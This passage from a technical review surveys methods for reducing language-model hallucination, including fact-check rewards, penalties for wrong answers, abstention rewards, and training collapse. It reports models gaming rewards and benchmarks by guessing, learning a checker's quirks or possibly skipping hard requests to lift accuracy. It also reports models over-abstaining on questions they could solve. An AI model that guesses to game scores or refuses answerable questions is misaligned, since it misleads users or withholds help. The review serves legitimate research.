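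Nearly half of the improvement came before any reinforcement learning. The researchers first had the model write ten answers to each question, then fine-tuned it on the answer with the highest share of supported claims. This raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 55.9%, although the answers became less detailed. So the same fact checks can also produce better labels. No people verified the results, and training and evaluation used versions of the same checking method, so the model may have learned some of that method's quirks.

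A single score for a long answer doesn't show the model which claim was wrong. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) attach a separate reward to the end of each statement. Their method, RLFH, also has the model check its own statements against Wikipedia and rate how informative they are. The average accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on three tests rose from 63.8% to 65.1% with one reward per answer, and to 66.8% with one reward per statement.

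The model also answered fewer requests for a biography, 59% compared with 73% before. If it declined the harder ones, that may have raised its accuracy score. Wen and colleagues warn that a model that checks itself could also approve its own errors.

### Showing the reward model the facts

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) worked on LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about images. GPT-4 had written many of its training answers from captions and the positions of objects, without seeing the images. The researchers asked crowdworkers to compare 10,000 pairs of new answers and choose the one in each pair with fewer hallucinations. They built the reward model from the fine-tuned chatbot, so the reward model also had trouble relating text to images and sometimes missed hallucinations.

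In their version, Fact-RLHF, the reward model also receives five human-written captions of the image. If an answer mentions a dog but none of the captions does, the mismatch gives the reward model some basis for lowering the score.

On MMHal-Bench, a test of 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, the fine-tuned model scored 1.8. Ordinary RLHF left the score at 1.8, while Fact-RLHF raised it to 2.1. On a test of general quality, the fine-tuned model scored 86.3, rising to 93.4 with ordinary RLHF and 94.1 with Fact-RLHF. Ordinary RLHF therefore improved GPT-4's ratings without reducing hallucination, which Sun and colleagues attribute to longer answers. Fact-RLHF also penalised length and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, so the captions may explain only part of its gain.

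The trained model still embellished. It named George Bush Intercontinental Airport when asked where someone had taken a photo. The reference answer is only that it is an airport in Houston, based on a sign welcoming visitors to the city.

The researchers also tried using the Fact-RLHF reward model to clean the labels. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training data and fine-tuned the model on the rest, but the score on MMHal-Bench hardly changed. They suggest that filtering made little difference because it gives the model no negative feedback on its own hallucinations, and that the reward model may have been too weak to find the bad labels.

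This test was preliminary and can't separate the two explanations. The remaining labels may have had the same faults as the ones the filter removed, since GPT-4 wrote both in the same way. Other results in the study suggest that labels did matter. Adding human-annotated examples to the fine-tuning data raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.3 to 1.8, a larger gain than Fact-RLHF added later.

### True answers from someone else

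The source of the answers that training favours also matters. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write biographies and measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. The share was 39.1% for the original model and 55.4% when it could look facts up. But fine-tuning the model on biographies written with lookup reduced its unaided share to 35.7%, while fine-tuning it on biographies it had written without lookup reduced the share to 37.9%.

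Preference training with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, made the difference larger. The share fell to 23.5% when the better-informed biographies were preferred over the model's own, but rose to 41.6% when both answers came from the unaided model and a fact check chose between them. This fits the earlier evidence on unfamiliar facts, because a model can't reliably reproduce facts that it had to look up.

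To train a general chatbot, Lin and colleagues first sorted requests by whether they called for facts. For the factual requests, they replaced the human-written labels with the model's own answers. They then added preference pairs based on fact checks to the usual pairs based on helpfulness. The table shows the share of supported claims for Llama 2 70B.

| Training | Biographies | Factual requests from Alpaca Eval | FAVA questions |
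|---|---|---|---|
| Standard labels and preferences | 42.3% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Own answers as labels | 46.3% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| Fact-checked preferences | 44.9% | 45.0% | 56.4% |
| Both changes | 47.9% | 48.7% | 58.9% |

Changing the labels helped more on biographies, and changing the preferences helped more on the other two tests. With both changes, the model was about as helpful as the standard one, winning 51.2% of comparisons against it. It also wrote slightly more correct claims per biography (25.9, up from 24.6) and fewer wrong ones (28.5, down from 35.0), so the improvement didn't come just from writing less.

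### When guessing pays

Fact checks alone don't determine what the model should do when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests encourage models to guess. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing can raise the score but can't lower it. In the search-date example, naming a month at random scores 1/24 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0.

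"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". A developer who trains or selects models for high scores on these tests will therefore favour models that guess. Adding separate hallucination tests won't change this if the main rankings still reward accuracy alone.

Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the model should have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

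p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points, by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. The random month would lose about 2.8.

The question has to include the threshold because people differ on how cautious a model should be. One model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers.

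### Training with a score for abstaining

Developers can use the same scores as rewards. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with documents from a search in *TruthRL*. The reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 50%. They also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which move the threshold to 25% and 75%. The last version is the same as the rule with t = 0.75, apart from scale.

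| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with some "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Reward, abstaining scores the same as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward, 25% threshold | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Reward, 50% threshold | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Reward, 75% threshold | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

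When abstaining scored the same as an error, the model almost never abstained, as expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Compared with that run, the 50% threshold lowered accuracy by 3.7 points but halved the wrong answers. Of the four runs, the one with the most right answers also had the most wrong ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it.

Abstention learned from the reward also carried over better to a new subject than abstention learned from the labels. Wei and colleagues put the "I don't know" labels on questions the model had failed 256 times. On school mathematics, the model trained on those labels abstained from 91.3% of the problems, although the original model could solve 83.0% of them. The model trained with the reward abstained from 2.7% and got 84.6% right. One likely reason is that GRPO compares abstaining with the model's current attempts.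 If one answer in the group is right, abstaining scores lower by comparison, so the incentive to abstain can fall as the model improves.

Training can reinforce abstaining only if the model sometimes abstains. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers on multiple-choice medical questions fell from 32.5% to 10.3% when abstaining earned a score of 0.3, and the model abstained from 41.0% of the questions. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone didn't reduce hallucination, because the original model wrote "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

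### Models that stop answering

Another model, Granite-3.3-2B, did worse on the same medical test. It never abstained when the score for abstaining was −0.5, and it abstained from every question when the score was 0.3. *KARL* (2026) also reports that the 1, 0 and −1 scores can make models abstain far more often while their accuracy falls. Once all the answers in a group are "I don't know", they score the same and the model stops learning.

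Kalai and colleagues' rule assumes that a model decides separately for each question. Training changes weights that all questions share, so repeatedly losing points on hard questions can also make the model stop answering easy ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse how this happens in a simplified model that answers with probability a. The reward's effect on a and the pull of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model are both proportional to a(1 − a). Both almost vanish as a approaches zero, so the penalty does little to restore answering once the model has nearly stopped. In their experiments, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

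GRPO can also undo the developer's choice of threshold. Its standard version divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In a group with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 3. A right answer in its place would get +2.65, so a model that rarely answers learns a threshold of 50%, even if the developer set 75%.

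Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer during training and report its confidence, c. The report is scored as 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is highest when c is the true chance of being right. After training, the developer withholds answers with low confidence. In their tests, this method improved accuracy and calibration, and the model answered more questions.

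*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) suggests watching the average success rate instead. The researchers rewarded a small Qwen model for right answers to school mathematics problems and gave a smaller reward for "I don't know". In every run where answering brought more reward on average than abstaining, the model was still answering more than a fifth of the problems at the end. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so a 75% threshold would have made abstaining the better choice on average. Their results on logic problems suggest starting with a lower threshold and raising it once the model has improved.

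*TIAR* (2026) adjusts the score for abstaining to the difficulty of the question. The score is 1 if all the model's attempts fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This strengthens the incentive to answer very easy questions and abstain on very hard ones, but answering and abstaining still have the same expected score when the model has a 50% chance of being right.

Checkers can cause the same collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based checker, their model abstained on about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. Such a checker may reject correct answers with unexpected wording. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1, a checker that accepted only 40% of correct answers would make abstaining the better choice even when the model's answer was certain to be right.

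A checker that accepts false claims rewards the model for inventing things. Even a sensible refinement can add errors. When Lin and colleagues tried to exempt sentences such as "Of course" from fact-checking, the share of supported claims in biographies fell from 45.0% to 42.9%, probably because the classifier often exempted the wrong sentences.

### How often current models guess

When Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, compared leading models in October and November 2026, the models still differed greatly in how often they guessed. The firm asks factual questions and, among those a model fails to answer correctly, measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

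The resulting rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, rather than among all questions. A model that answered 70 of 100 questions correctly and had a rate of 50% would give 15 wrong answers and abstain 15 times. An overly cautious model can also have a low rate, since a model that abstained from every question would score 0%.

The rates don't show which part of training caused them. A model might guess because its example answers never admitted ignorance, because raters preferred confident answers, or because a reward gave no credit for abstaining. To tell these possible causes apart, someone would have to retrain the same model with one of them changed.
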